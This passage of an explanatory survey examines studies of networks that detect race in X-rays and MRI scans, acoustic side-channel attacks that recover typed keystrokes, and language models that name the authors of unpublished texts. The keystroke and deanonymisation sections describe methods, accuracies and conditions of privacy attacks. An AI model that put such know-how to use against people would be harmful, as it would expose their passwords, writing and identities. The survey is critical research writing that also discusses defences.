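Shrinking the images had a similar result. The AUC was above 0.95 for images at least 160 pixels wide, and networks still beat chance on images of only 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise to the images lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them separately lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. In the noise and blurring tests, the team altered only the test images, so the networks may have done worse because they had not been trained on such images.

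Networks trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital did about as well as the others, so differences between machines or hospitals cannot fully explain the result. After these tests, Gichoya and colleagues could not name any feature that accounted for it.

### The search for the signal

The results from tiny images suggested that shades of grey might matter even without any structure. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested this on 298,827 X-rays from three American health centres and MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital that Gichoya's team had also used. They counted the pixels of each shade in each image. From these counts alone, their best model separated Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.99 for networks given whole images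 in the same study.

The 0.77 comes from pooled data, and the sources differed greatly in their share of Black patients, so the model may partly have recognised the source, as the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues did. Similar models scored 0.60 within MIMIC-CXR and 0.73 within the Minnesota data. When Burns and colleagues restricted the data to one model of X-ray machine and one voltage, the counts still predicted race. So grey levels carry some information about race, but much less than the whole image does. They may also reflect body build, as the team acknowledges, because a larger body changes how much of the image is light or dark.

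*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* suggests three features in chest X-rays that a person can see. They came from exaggerating one visual attribute at a time, the method described in the section on the retina. When the classifier's score for "Black" rose, the bones stood out more and the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs. When the score fell, the upper lungs became larger. The expert panel linked the more prominent bones to denser bone and warned that the findings might also reflect unequal screening and diagnosis of lung disease.

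Hospitals may also take X-rays of different groups in different ways. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, it enters through the front, often because the patient is too ill to leave the bed. According to the supplement to the same study, 31.1% of X-rays of Black patients were PA views, compared with 24.1% for white patients. For a yes-or-no factor like this, the AUC is easy to calculate:

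AUC = ½ + ½ (0.311 − 0.241) = 0.535

Someone who knew only the view could therefore do slightly better than guessing. But the view also affects posture, the apparent size of the heart and the position of the collarbones, and is related to how ill the patient is.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) examined such differences. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites it as evidence that the view and other technical settings contribute substantially to race recognition. A network trained on data like those above could learn to use a PA view as weak evidence that the patient is Black. This would shift its scores for many patients, but a difference of seven percentage points cannot by itself produce an AUC of 0.97.

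Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *RadDiff*, attributing race recognition largely to non-biological factors. RadDiff is an AI system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. One model writes captions, a second proposes differences based on the captions and small samples of images, and a third scores each proposal on the full sets. The team first trained a classifier to tell white, Asian and Black patients apart, and it was about 75% accurate. They then had RadDiff compare the images the classifier most confidently labelled white with those it most confidently labelled Asian.

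The differences it listed for white patients included the positions of breathing tubes and of ports implanted for giving drugs. For Asian patients, seven of the top ten differences were about how normal the images looked, compared with none for white patients. Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on medical devices and other circumstances of care instead of anatomy.

The evidence for this is weak. RadDiff lists differences between sets of images, and the team did not test whether removing those differences changed the classifier's answers. The captions came from a model trained to describe what radiologists write about, so RadDiff is much more likely to mention a tube than a slight difference in the shape of the ribs. It also ranked the correct difference first in only 47% of cases on the team's own benchmark. Gichoya and colleagues tested how well disease labels predicted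 race. The labels included medical devices and "no finding", and all of them together reached an AUC of at most 0.61. Devices and apparent health may contribute, but they cannot explain most of the result in those data.

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of a heart MRI scan reveal a person's race. It used scans of 218 Black and 218 white UK Biobank volunteers, matched for age and sex and all scanned at one site. A network identified race correctly in 95.9% of cases. Accuracy fell to 55.4%, close to guessing, when the team cropped the images tightly around the heart, but was 91.3% when they instead blurred the heart and left the rest. So most of the usable signal lay outside the heart, and the team suggests fat under the skin as a likely source.

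In half of the test images, however, the network's heat map was strongest over image artefacts, such as faint echoes of the skin and fat. By chance, the white volunteers had been scanned in earlier years on average, so small changes in the scanning procedure may have helped the network. When the team later studied another task, tracing the outline of the heart, it matched the scan years and saw no change.

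The network that saw only the cropped images also seems to have missed some signal in the heart, because another network, given only expert tracings of the heart, identified race with 74.2% accuracy. Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy fell to 55.4%, the same figure as for the cropped images, when they matched the volunteers for BMI as well as age. That is surprisingly low, because the groups' average BMI differed by only 1.7 points. This difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, so matching for BMI alone should not remove nearly all of the signal. The result needs repeating before anyone concludes that body size explains race recognition in heart scans.

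The partial explanations so far include grey levels, visible bones, tissue outside the organ of interest, and the way hospitals take the images. None of these studies tested whether these factors together reproduce an AUC of 0.97. Their findings also conflict on whether bodies or hospital practices matter more, and the answer may differ between X-rays and MRI scans. Five years after *Reading Race* appeared, models' ability to recognize race is well established but only partly explained, so evaluators have had to decide how to respond to it without knowing its source.

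### Do diagnostic models use race?

The networks that hospitals want to use are trained to detect disease, but they might also rely on race. Banerjee and colleagues warned that such a network could misclassify every Black patient and radiologists looking at the same images would not notice. To test whether diagnostic models pick up race at all, they trained a network to detect disease and then probed it for race. The probe's AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

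This shows that the network encoded race, but not that it used race to diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless concluded that models are likely to "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The 2022 article also states that models "appear to make use of this capability", but it reports no new disparities in diagnosis.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence for the concern in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained models to detect diseases of the chest, eye and skin, and measured how well they could predict race, age and sex from each model's internal numbers. MIT News (2024) reported that the models that encoded these traits best also had the largest gaps in performance between groups. But this is a correlation between models, and something else might increase both encoding and unfairness. *Detecting shortcut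 learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes a stricter test, in which researchers make a model encode a trait more or less strongly and measure whether its unfairness changes.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared diagnostic models with a network trained only on everyday photographs, to see how much race information to expect in a network whose task does not require it. According to Sutariya and Petersen's summary, the diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as the photograph network did. So a probe may find race in a diagnostic model because general-purpose visual features capture it, not necessarily because training on disease made race more important.

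Glocker and colleagues also resampled their test sets so that racial groups were more alike in age and disease rates. Some of the differences in error rates shrank, which suggests that part of the original disparity came from differences in the mix of patients in each group.

The same group's findings were less reassuring for a foundation model, a large model that other teams adapt to their own tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) analysed 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. According to RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), the model's internal numbers differed significantly between Asian and Black patients, and it performed unevenly across groups. A finding about one diagnostic model may therefore not apply to another.

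Sutariya and Petersen measured encoding in a more carefully trained diagnostic model. They used one frontal X-ray per patient and rotated and flipped the training images to vary them. They could recover race with an AUC of only 0.64, far below the figures in *Reading Race*, though both teams used MIMIC-CXR. Cropping the images to the lungs made no difference on new MIMIC-CXR patients. On X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, cropping lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis (0.742 and 0.738).

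Sutariya and Petersen describe cropping as a way to reduce "racial shortcut learning", but they measured how much race was encoded. With cropping, the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on the Stanford images and rose from 0.033 to 0.035 on the Boston images. These small, inconsistent changes are little evidence that cropping made diagnosis fairer.

#### Removing race from the model's internal numbers

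In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models rely on patient traits, using much the same removal test that Sharma used for age and sex. They applied it to six pretrained models, 24 traits and ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs, using 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. The test removed only the part of a model's internal numbers that varied linearly with the trait.

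| Trait | AUC for recovering the trait | Average loss in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded race more strongly than heart failure, but removing heart failure reduced performance about 12 times as much as removing race. A trait's association with the finding in patients' records predicted the drop far better than how strongly the models encoded the trait. This makes sense because a classifier gains little from a trait that is only weakly related to the disease it is meant to detect.

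The method has two limits. First, a small neural network could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91 after the removal, so a more flexible disease classifier might use what remained. When the team tried a non-linear form of removal on five of the traits, race and sex still mattered least. Second, the team retrained the disease classifier after each removal, which let it replace the lost information with related features. A small drop in performance therefore shows that the classifier does not need the removed information, but the original classifier may still have used it.

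Removing race did not make the models fairer either. The gap in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups was 0.071 before and 0.070 after. Part of this gap is probably noise from the smaller groups, because the groups' average scores were close, between 0.752 and 0.767. But if a gap remains afterward, removing race from a model's internal numbers is unlikely to fix it.

#### One threshold for everyone

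A model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still make more errors in one of them. Suppose it adds 0.1 to every score in one group. Each group's AUC stays the same, but if the hospital uses one threshold for all patients, that group will have more false alarms and fewer missed cases.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in many models. They built 117 classifiers for chest X-rays by combining nine public image models with 13 findings, and gave each classifier a single threshold. They then compared racial groups within each of two hospitals, so differences between the hospitals could not affect the result. No classifier showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, but false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 classifiers at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford.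 Per 100 X-rays without the finding, the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms in Boston and six at Stanford.

The models may have ranked some groups less accurately than others, even though no difference in AUC was significant. In Boston, a typical classifier needed a gap of about 0.08 to reach significance even before the correction for multiple tests, so the tests could have missed smaller real differences. The false-alarm result is more secure, because it remained significant in 88 classifiers after the team also held the view and the patient's age constant, and it appeared even with an image model whose internal settings were random.

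These differences do not show whether the models use race. The same pattern would appear if a model recognised race and added a fixed amount to one group's scores, or if it ignored race but one group's X-rays looked more abnormal on average, for example because its members came to hospital when they were sicker. Lotfinia and colleagues make no claim about the cause. They suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Lotter had already reduced a racial difference in missed disease by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views, which does not require knowing a patient's race.

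Later studies give little evidence that diagnostic models depend heavily on race, though the early concern was reasonable and the disparities that prompted it were real. A model may encode race without causing harm through it, and 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays can harm patients whether or not the model uses race. Evaluators therefore need to compare error rates between groups at the threshold the hospital will use. This requires a record of patients' race, which is why Gichoya and colleagues recommend including it in medical image collections where possible.

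## Keystrokes identified from their sound

A side channel is a physical by-product of a computation or an action that reveals what was computed or done. For example, a chip uses slightly more power for some calculations than for others, and an old dot-matrix printer makes different noises for different letters. Nobody puts the information there on purpose, unlike the hidden messages that a later section covers. The sound of typing is also a side channel. People in the room can hear that someone is typing, and roughly how fast, but generally not which keys the person is pressing.

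Spies exploited such leaks long before anyone used neural networks to do so. Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023), in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*, recount that British agents in the 1950s used the sounds of a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy, and that a 1982 document from the US National Security Agency listed sound as a source of leaks. Security researchers therefore started from the general principle that someone may learn a secret by measuring a physical process that varies with it, whereas the medical findings grew out of work on other questions. The principle suggests which channels to test, but experiments are needed to measure how much information each one carries.

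### Why keys sound different

In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004), IBM researchers Asonov and Agrawal described the best-known early experiment on keyboards. They hypothesized that clicks differ slightly from key to key, although the clicks "sound similar to the human ear". They trained a small neural network on presses of 30 keys and tested it on 300 new presses, ten per key. The network identified 79% correctly, compared with about 3% for guessing.

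Asonov and Agrawal tested no listeners, so their experiment does not show how well people could identify keys by sound, with or without practice. The space bar, at least, is easy to recognize. Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, could pick it out by ear in their recordings.

Asonov and Agrawal also tested three explanations for why the keys sound different: the neighbouring keys affect the sound, the keys themselves differ microscopically, or the plastic plate that holds the keys sounds different in different places. First they removed several neighbouring keys, and the network still recognised the ones it had learned. Then they swapped the K and L keys, and the network identified each as the other, so it was responding to the key's position and not to the piece of plastic. Finally they cut keys out of the plate, each on its own small piece, and a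 network trained on those could not tell them apart. They concluded that the plate acts like a drum, which sounds different depending on where it is struck.

These tests involved only two keys and about 20 presses each. They are still stronger evidence about the cause than anything available for the retina or the chest X-ray, because the researchers could change the suspected cause and see whether the network's output changed. They could not do the same with eyes by swapping parts between patients. Correct labels are also easy to get with keyboards, since the experimenter knows which key was pressed.

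### What the 95% rests on

Harrison and colleagues brought the subject to wide attention in 2023. They pressed each of the 36 letter and digit keys on a single MacBook Pro 25 times. A network trained on most of these presses identified 95% of the rest from a nearby phone's recording and 93% from a recording made by Zoom, compared with 2.8% for random guessing. However, the conditions were favourable in several ways.

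Harrison and colleagues trained and tested their network on the same laptop. They suggest that an attack on one laptop could work on many others of the same model, because they all have the same keyboard, but they did not test a second machine. Asonov and Agrawal had tested three desktop keyboards of the same type. Their network, trained on one of them, identified 79% of keystrokes on that keyboard and 28% on the second. On both other keyboards, the correct key was among the network's first four guesses only about half the time.

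Harrison and colleagues also pressed one key 25 times in a row before moving on to the next, whereas in ordinary typing fingers move between keys and the sounds can overlap. Each key had its own sound file, so its training and test presses shared whatever background noise was in that file. A network could identify the key partly from that noise, much as the pneumonia network could recognise the hospital. The errors suggest that it did use the sound of the keys, since five of the nine mistakes on the phone recordings were only one key away from the right answer, as one would expect if position on the keyboard determines the sound. But the study has no test that rules out the use of background noise.

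Those nine mistakes came from 180 test presses, an average of five presses per key. With so few presses, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 91% to 97%, and the gap between the phone and Zoom is only three or four presses. Later studies have little room to improve accuracy on these recordings. *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains of 5.0 percentage points for the phone and 5.9 for Zoom, which leaves almost no errors.

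The Zoom result is the weaker of the two. The typist was alone in the meeting and recorded it on the same laptop, so the 93% accuracy was not measured on audio received by another participant. The result also depended on how the team divided the data. With a random division, the network reached 96% on the presses used to check its progress. When the team instead represented every key equally in each part, which should not make the task harder, the best score was 52%. Harrison and colleagues suggest that Zoom's noise reduction may have distorted some keys more than others, but they did not confirm this.

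News coverage largely ignored these limits. A reader commenting on the blog post *Using Machine Learning to Detect Keystrokes* (Schneier, 2023) quotes Harrison as objecting that articles were "generalising my very specific example".

### Other keyboards and background noise

In *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the ability transfers to other keyboards. They recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards and trained four standard networks on the recordings from some of those keyboards. The networks identified 88% to 95% of presses on the keyboards used in training, but only 48% to 58% on keyboards left out of training. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 49.6% for the network with the same basic design as Harrison's.

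The team's explanation is that the networks had learned the sound of each keyboard as well as the sounds of the keys. Each laptop's case and switches affect every sound it makes, and a network can rely on that effect as long as the laptop stays the same. The evidence for this is fairly good. A probe could identify the keyboard 94.2% of the time from the internal numbers of one version of the team's own network. In another version, built to ignore differences between keyboards, the probe's accuracy fell to 21.7%. That version identified 81.3% of presses correctly on unfamiliar keyboards, more than the first version did, and 98.9% on familiar ones.

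Background noise can reduce accuracy even more. Przybytniowska, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Deep Learning for Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards. Sterile vs. Noisy Environments*, trained a network on key presses recorded in a quiet home. It identified 87.6% of presses correctly in the same quiet conditions, but only 13.5% with street noise, a dishwasher or a washing machine in the background. A network of a different design, trained only on the noisy recordings, identified 78.7% correctly in noise and 71.0% in quiet. The noisy recordings therefore still contained enough information to identify most presses, and the first network failed because its training had not included noise. The recordings come from one family of keyboards and a few typists.

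An evaluator who tested only the network trained in quiet would have concluded that background noise makes keystrokes unrecognisable. The 2023 result could mislead an evaluator in the opposite direction, into expecting an eavesdropper in a café to identify 95% of keystrokes.

### Ordinary typing

*Automated Acoustic Side-Channel Attack on Keyboard Inputs via Combined Video–Audio Analysis* (Vranješ, Stančić and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real online programming lectures. The lecturer's screen showed what each keystroke had produced, which gave the team a label for every sound. Their network identified 98.1% of held-out presses across 50 keys, which shows that high accuracy does not require someone to press one key 25 times in a row. The result is weaker evidence that the network would work on a stranger's typing, because the team still adapted it to each new typist with labelled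 examples.

An eavesdropper usually has no recordings of the target's keyboard labelled with the keys pressed. In 2005, Li Zhuang, Feng Zhou and Doug Tygar showed that the text can be recovered without such labels if the person is typing English. About fifteen minutes of typing was enough, according to *Acoustic Snooping on Typed Information*, a blog post from CITP, a research centre at Princeton. The problem resembles a newspaper cryptogram, in which the solver can tell when a symbol recurs and uses the patterns of English to work out which letter it stands for.

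Okada and colleagues tested a modern version of this idea on three short business emails, typed on four laptops. They measured success by the number of single-character edits needed to turn the reconstruction into the true text:

score = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

After 150 keystrokes, less than a minute of typing, the average score was 0.941, or about nine edits. After 100 keystrokes it was 0.442. One would expect such a steep change from a cryptogram, because several readings fit a very short text and only one fits a longer text. A method from the 2005 study scored 0.397 after 150 keystrokes on the same recordings, even with a modern language model correcting its output. Earlier tests used weaker methods, so they understated how much can be learned from the sounds.

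These results also come from favourable conditions. The team checked the detected keystrokes by hand and corrected any errors. In a larger set of recordings, the typists' median pace was about 37 words a minute, slow enough to keep the presses apart. In the online meeting tests, another participant did receive the sound, but the team switched off noise suppression. Scores in those tests generally reached about 0.9 after 200 to 250 keystrokes. In one test with a listener at the other end of a shared desk, loud chatter reduced the score to between 0.26 and 0.38, while steady noise of the same loudness barely affected it. A score of 0.26 may mean almost complete failure, since any two English texts have some letters and spaces in common.

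### How much comes from the sound

A system that reconstructs typed sentences from sound gets some letters from the recording and infers others from knowledge of English. Testing it on gibberish helps separate the two. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Maurya, 2026) tested a system on typing heard over internet calls. With a language model's help, the system got 8.1% of characters wrong in ordinary text and about 28% wrong in gibberish. Most characters in the gibberish were still right, so the sound alone carries a good deal of information, but the accuracy on ordinary text overstates how well the system distinguishes keys.

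Passwords show the same difference. Maurya and colleagues found that a language model raised the share of passwords recovered without error by 8 to 12 percentage points for human-chosen passwords, but by no more than two or three for random ones. Their results for sentences are harder to accept. They report that 81.3% of characters were correct and 42.6% of sentences were perfect before any language model was used. If errors were independent, a 40-character sentence would be perfect about once in 4,000 attempts. The errors would have to be concentrated in some of the sentences, perhaps those typed on the most difficult keyboards, but the paper does not discuss this.

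### Published defences

Asonov and Agrawal thought keys sound different because they strike different parts of one plate. They therefore proposed, but did not build, a keyboard with separate mountings or a plate that does not carry vibrations, which should make the keys sound alike. Przybytniowska and colleagues also favour reducing the sound at its source, with silent switches or dampening covers. They consider masking noise a weak defence because a network trained on noisy recordings can still identify keystrokes. Okada and colleagues suggest adding soft desk mats, because vibrations also travel through furniture.

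The simplest advice for calls is to mute the microphone while typing. Okada and colleagues also want meeting software to suppress typing noise by default, but they did not measure how well this protects users. Harrison and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which software mixed fake keystrokes into the outgoing sound. This worked better than white noise, which programs can easily filter out. In another earlier study, touch typing reduced recognition from 64% to 40%.

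Harrison and colleagues also recommend random passwords, because an eavesdropper can't use language patterns to guess them. This offers limited protection when the network has been trained on the same type of keyboard. Przybytniowska and colleagues had their system guess random 12-character passwords in order of likelihood, and half of the 25 trials needed no more than two guesses. The average was 88 because a few trials took hundreds. The test used only five different passwords. A second login step, such as a code from a phone or a fingerprint, protects the account even if someone recovers the password, but it doesn't protect the emails and documents that people type after logging in.

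## Authors identified from short unpublished texts

People discovered by accident that language models can name the author of an unsigned text, whereas the researchers who recorded keyboards were looking for a leak. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and the best-known early reports concern its base model. A base model has only learned to predict how a text continues. Developers normally train it further to behave as an assistant before releasing it.

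Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, tried to use the base model as a writing assistant by having it simulate a conversation about something he was writing. The simulated assistant kept insisting that the text was by Drexler. A Haskell programmer with some reputation in her field gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post. After about two rounds, it produced a link, with her name in it, to the repository that held the draft.

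In hindsight, it makes sense that a text predictor would learn to identify authors. Drexler's next sentence will differ from anyone else's, so a model predicts better if it can tell who is writing. But both reports are second-hand, and neither includes a count of failures. The model may also have identified Drexler from his subject.

### The case for open-ended observation

A forum essay that relayed both reports argued that the usual tests, which give a chat model set tasks in set conditions, would have missed the ability. Models recognize authors more readily when they can continue a text in any direction. Training a model as an assistant can also suppress the ability, because developers discourage bold guesses that may be false.

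The essay compares this with the study of animals. Jane Goodall spent years living near chimpanzees and saw behaviour no one would have thought to test for. A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence, but only on a question someone has already asked.

One objection is that evaluators should spend their time on more dangerous abilities, such as breaking into secure accounts. According to the essay, evaluations should also help forecast what later models can do, and nobody can list in advance every ability that will matter. Another objection is that recognising writers is unimpressive and to be expected from a program trained on much of the internet. But the ability still surprised many people who had thought about what models can do.

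This is a good argument about how to find abilities, and a later section covers attempts to automate the search. But open-ended observation can't show how often a model is right, for which writers, or from what clues. For author recognition, those questions went largely unanswered until 2026.

### Kelsey Piper's test

When a new model comes out, the journalist Kelsey Piper gives it some of her unpublished drafts and asks who wrote them. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) described testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 this way in April 2026. The first text was 125 words from the opening of a column about political television.

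| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay | Piper | Piper | not reported |

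The wrong answers are also names of published writers, and several are plausible. The previous version, Opus 4.6, attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer.

To check whether the model was using her account information to identify her, Piper used a private mode with the memory feature off, had a friend repeat the test on another computer, and ran it through the programming interface (API), which bypasses the chat app. All three gave the same result. Account settings can affect the answer, as one of Piper's readers found. The reader at first got different names, then realised that most of them came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's own settings. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got "Kelsey Piper".

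Some of the texts contained clues to their author. Piper has written about education and competitive debating, and the college essay describes debating. She concedes that the political column greatly narrowed the list of possible authors. The film review and the novel are better evidence, because she had never published in either genre.

Another explanation in the same reader comments is that a model may have learned that Piper is a likely answer to this kind of question, because few people publish articles about asking a model to guess who they are. Piper's results give this idea some support. A friend with little public writing let her test some messages from a group chat. Opus 4.7 did not identify the friend, but it guessed two other members of the group, one of them Piper. Piper thinks this happened because friends pick up one another's writing habits. Testing these explanations would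 require giving the model many similar texts by other people and counting how often it wrongly answers "Piper".

### Other writers try it

Other writers soon ran the test on themselves. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished novel to identify her, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. The 124-word figure is for the passage that worked best, so Claude probably needed more words from most passages.

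*Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Claude reliably named Stevens from his writing, though it said it knew nothing about him when asked directly. Stevens describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet.

One person had less success, and was identified from only four of eight texts, all four on subjects that pointed to their author. The other four were in much the same style as that person's public writing. Another blogger asked Opus 4.7 for its five best guesses on each of several articles. The blogger came first every time, but the other guesses were all members of the same online community, many of whom write quite differently. This suggests that the model partly worked out which community the text came from and then chose among its members.

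We can't calculate a success rate from these reports, because people are more likely to write about a startling success than a failure. Users call the ability "truesight", and the writer Gwern keeps a *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* of links about it. Several of the 2026 entries have titles about Opus 4.7 recognising a particular person, but none has a title about it failing to.

### Tests with supplied texts

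Before Piper's test, researchers had measured a slightly different ability. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) gave models one text and a set of others, all without authors' names, and asked which of the others were by the same author. In one version, the model saw the abstract of a research paper and had to find another by the same author among 49 abstracts, nine of which were by that author. A random pick would be right 18.4% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time.

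Much of this accuracy may have come from the subject matter, since researchers tend to write several papers on the same topic. A simple program that chose the abstract closest in meaning was right 46% of the time. When Wen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to ignore the topic and attend to style, its score fell to 53%. Each figure rests on only ten target papers, so the drop could be due to chance. The model could also still have used the topic, which remained in the text.

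A stricter version used opinion articles from *The Guardian*. Every pair by the same author covered two different topics, and every pair by different authors shared a topic, so judging by topic would give the wrong answer. With equal numbers of each, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 51% of the same-author pairs and wrongly matched about 18% of the others, a precision of 74%. It was right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. Most of the other models did little better than chance.

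More recent tests of small models give no sign that every language model can identify authors from their writing. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) had small, freely available models choose from a fixed list of authors. Even with samples of each author's writing to compare, the top model scored 43.3% on the set of authors where it did best.

#### Memory or style?

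Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, gave Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, single sentences of 20 to 50 words and asked it to name the author without a list to choose from. The sentences came from 81 novels by 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937. The model named the right author for 33% of the sentences, and for 88% of those by Charles Dickens. Its accuracy was higher for authors with longer Wikipedia pages (a correlation of 0.65). Hicke and Mimno used page length as a measure of fame.

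The researchers attribute most of this success to memorization. The novels are widely available online, so the model had probably seen these exact sentences before. Another model, Flan-T5 XL, named the right author for only one sentence in the test set.

Hicke and Mimno then trained both models further on sentences from two novels by each author, and both got more than half of the test sentences right. On a third novel, held out of this training, the models got roughly 24% right, about 6.5 times chance. So a single sentence carries some trace of its author that a model can learn. Shuffling the words in each sentence lowered accuracy so much that Flan-T5 XL did worse than a simple program that only counts words. The models must therefore have relied heavily on word order, which traditional methods of counting common words ignore.

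The models also tended to name the same two or three authors in most of their wrong answers. George Gissing was among the two most common wrong answers for every language model in the study. A model that overuses a name looks good at identifying authors whenever that name happens to be right, which is the worry about "Kelsey Piper" as an answer.

### Fifteen thousand confidential reviews

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, studied Piper's question in a large experiment. They gave the model one text and asked it to name its author, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The main collection was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The conference never published the reviews or said who wrote them, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé, a team member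 who had helped run the conference, did these tests alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

The other main collections were public, but nearly all their texts appeared after the models' training data ends. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. For papers, naming any one of the authors counted as correct.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
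|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential ICML reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Signed journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

A random guess among the ICML reviewers would be right about once in 3,342 attempts, and the models were not given the list of reviewers. When the team gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public reviewer list for a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The figures for journal reviews are low partly because reviewers used AI. A detector classified about half of those reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 39% of the rest.

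These results show that the ability is real, but that Piper's result from 125 words is not typical. Fable 5.2 named the author of only four of the 29 stories under 500 words, and of 13 of the 30 longest, which had more than 4,000 words each. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words.

The models' stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Fable 5.2 stated at least 25% confidence for a quarter of the public texts, and 87% of those answers were correct. In only 0.3% of all its answers on public texts did it give a wrong name with at least 80% confidence. So an average accuracy of 27% on public texts understates how much the model reveals about the people it recognises.

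In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied a different ability from the one Desai tested. Their system did work that would take a human investigator hours, but it could search the internet and compare profiles, while Desai's models had to rely on what they had already learned.

### Fame in the training data

Fable 5.2 identified people much more often when they had published more. It named the author of 4% of stories by writers without a profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings there. On Reddit, its accuracy rose from 2% for accounts with no posts in the same community over the previous year to 69% for accounts with more than 500.

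Desai and colleagues also gave each model only a name and asked it to rate how familiar it was with that person, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the author for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted which accounts it could identify better than the number of posts did (AUC 0.89 versus 0.78). The ratings are imperfect, which fits what Stevens saw. About one in six of Opus 5.5's correct answers on Reddit were for accounts it had said it knew little or nothing about.

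Average accuracy therefore depends mostly on whose writing an evaluator collects. Machine-learning researchers publish a lot online, and journalists like Piper publish even more. Piper found the same limit when she tried texts by friends who had published little under their own names, and Opus 4.7 identified none of them.

The same figures show how misleading selective reporting can be. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the Reddit users from at least one comment. If 100 such users tried the test and only the ones it identified posted their results, the public would see about 26 successes and no failures.

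### Topic and wording

A specialist's subject can narrow the possible authors to a few people. Desai and colleagues tested how much a paper's topic helps a model identify who wrote it, using 34 recent papers that a detector had classified as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named an author of 12% of the papers from the keywords and 53% from the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author of 76%.

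Style explains only part of the increase from 53% to 76%, because a full paper also contains more subject matter, including references to the authors' earlier work. The test on journal reviews separates style from topic better. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28% of the time from the review itself, but only 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, so the paper's topic reveals very little about who reviewed it. Some reviews still contain obvious clues, though. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews cited the reviewer's own work, but they account for about a quarter of Fable 5.2's correct answers.

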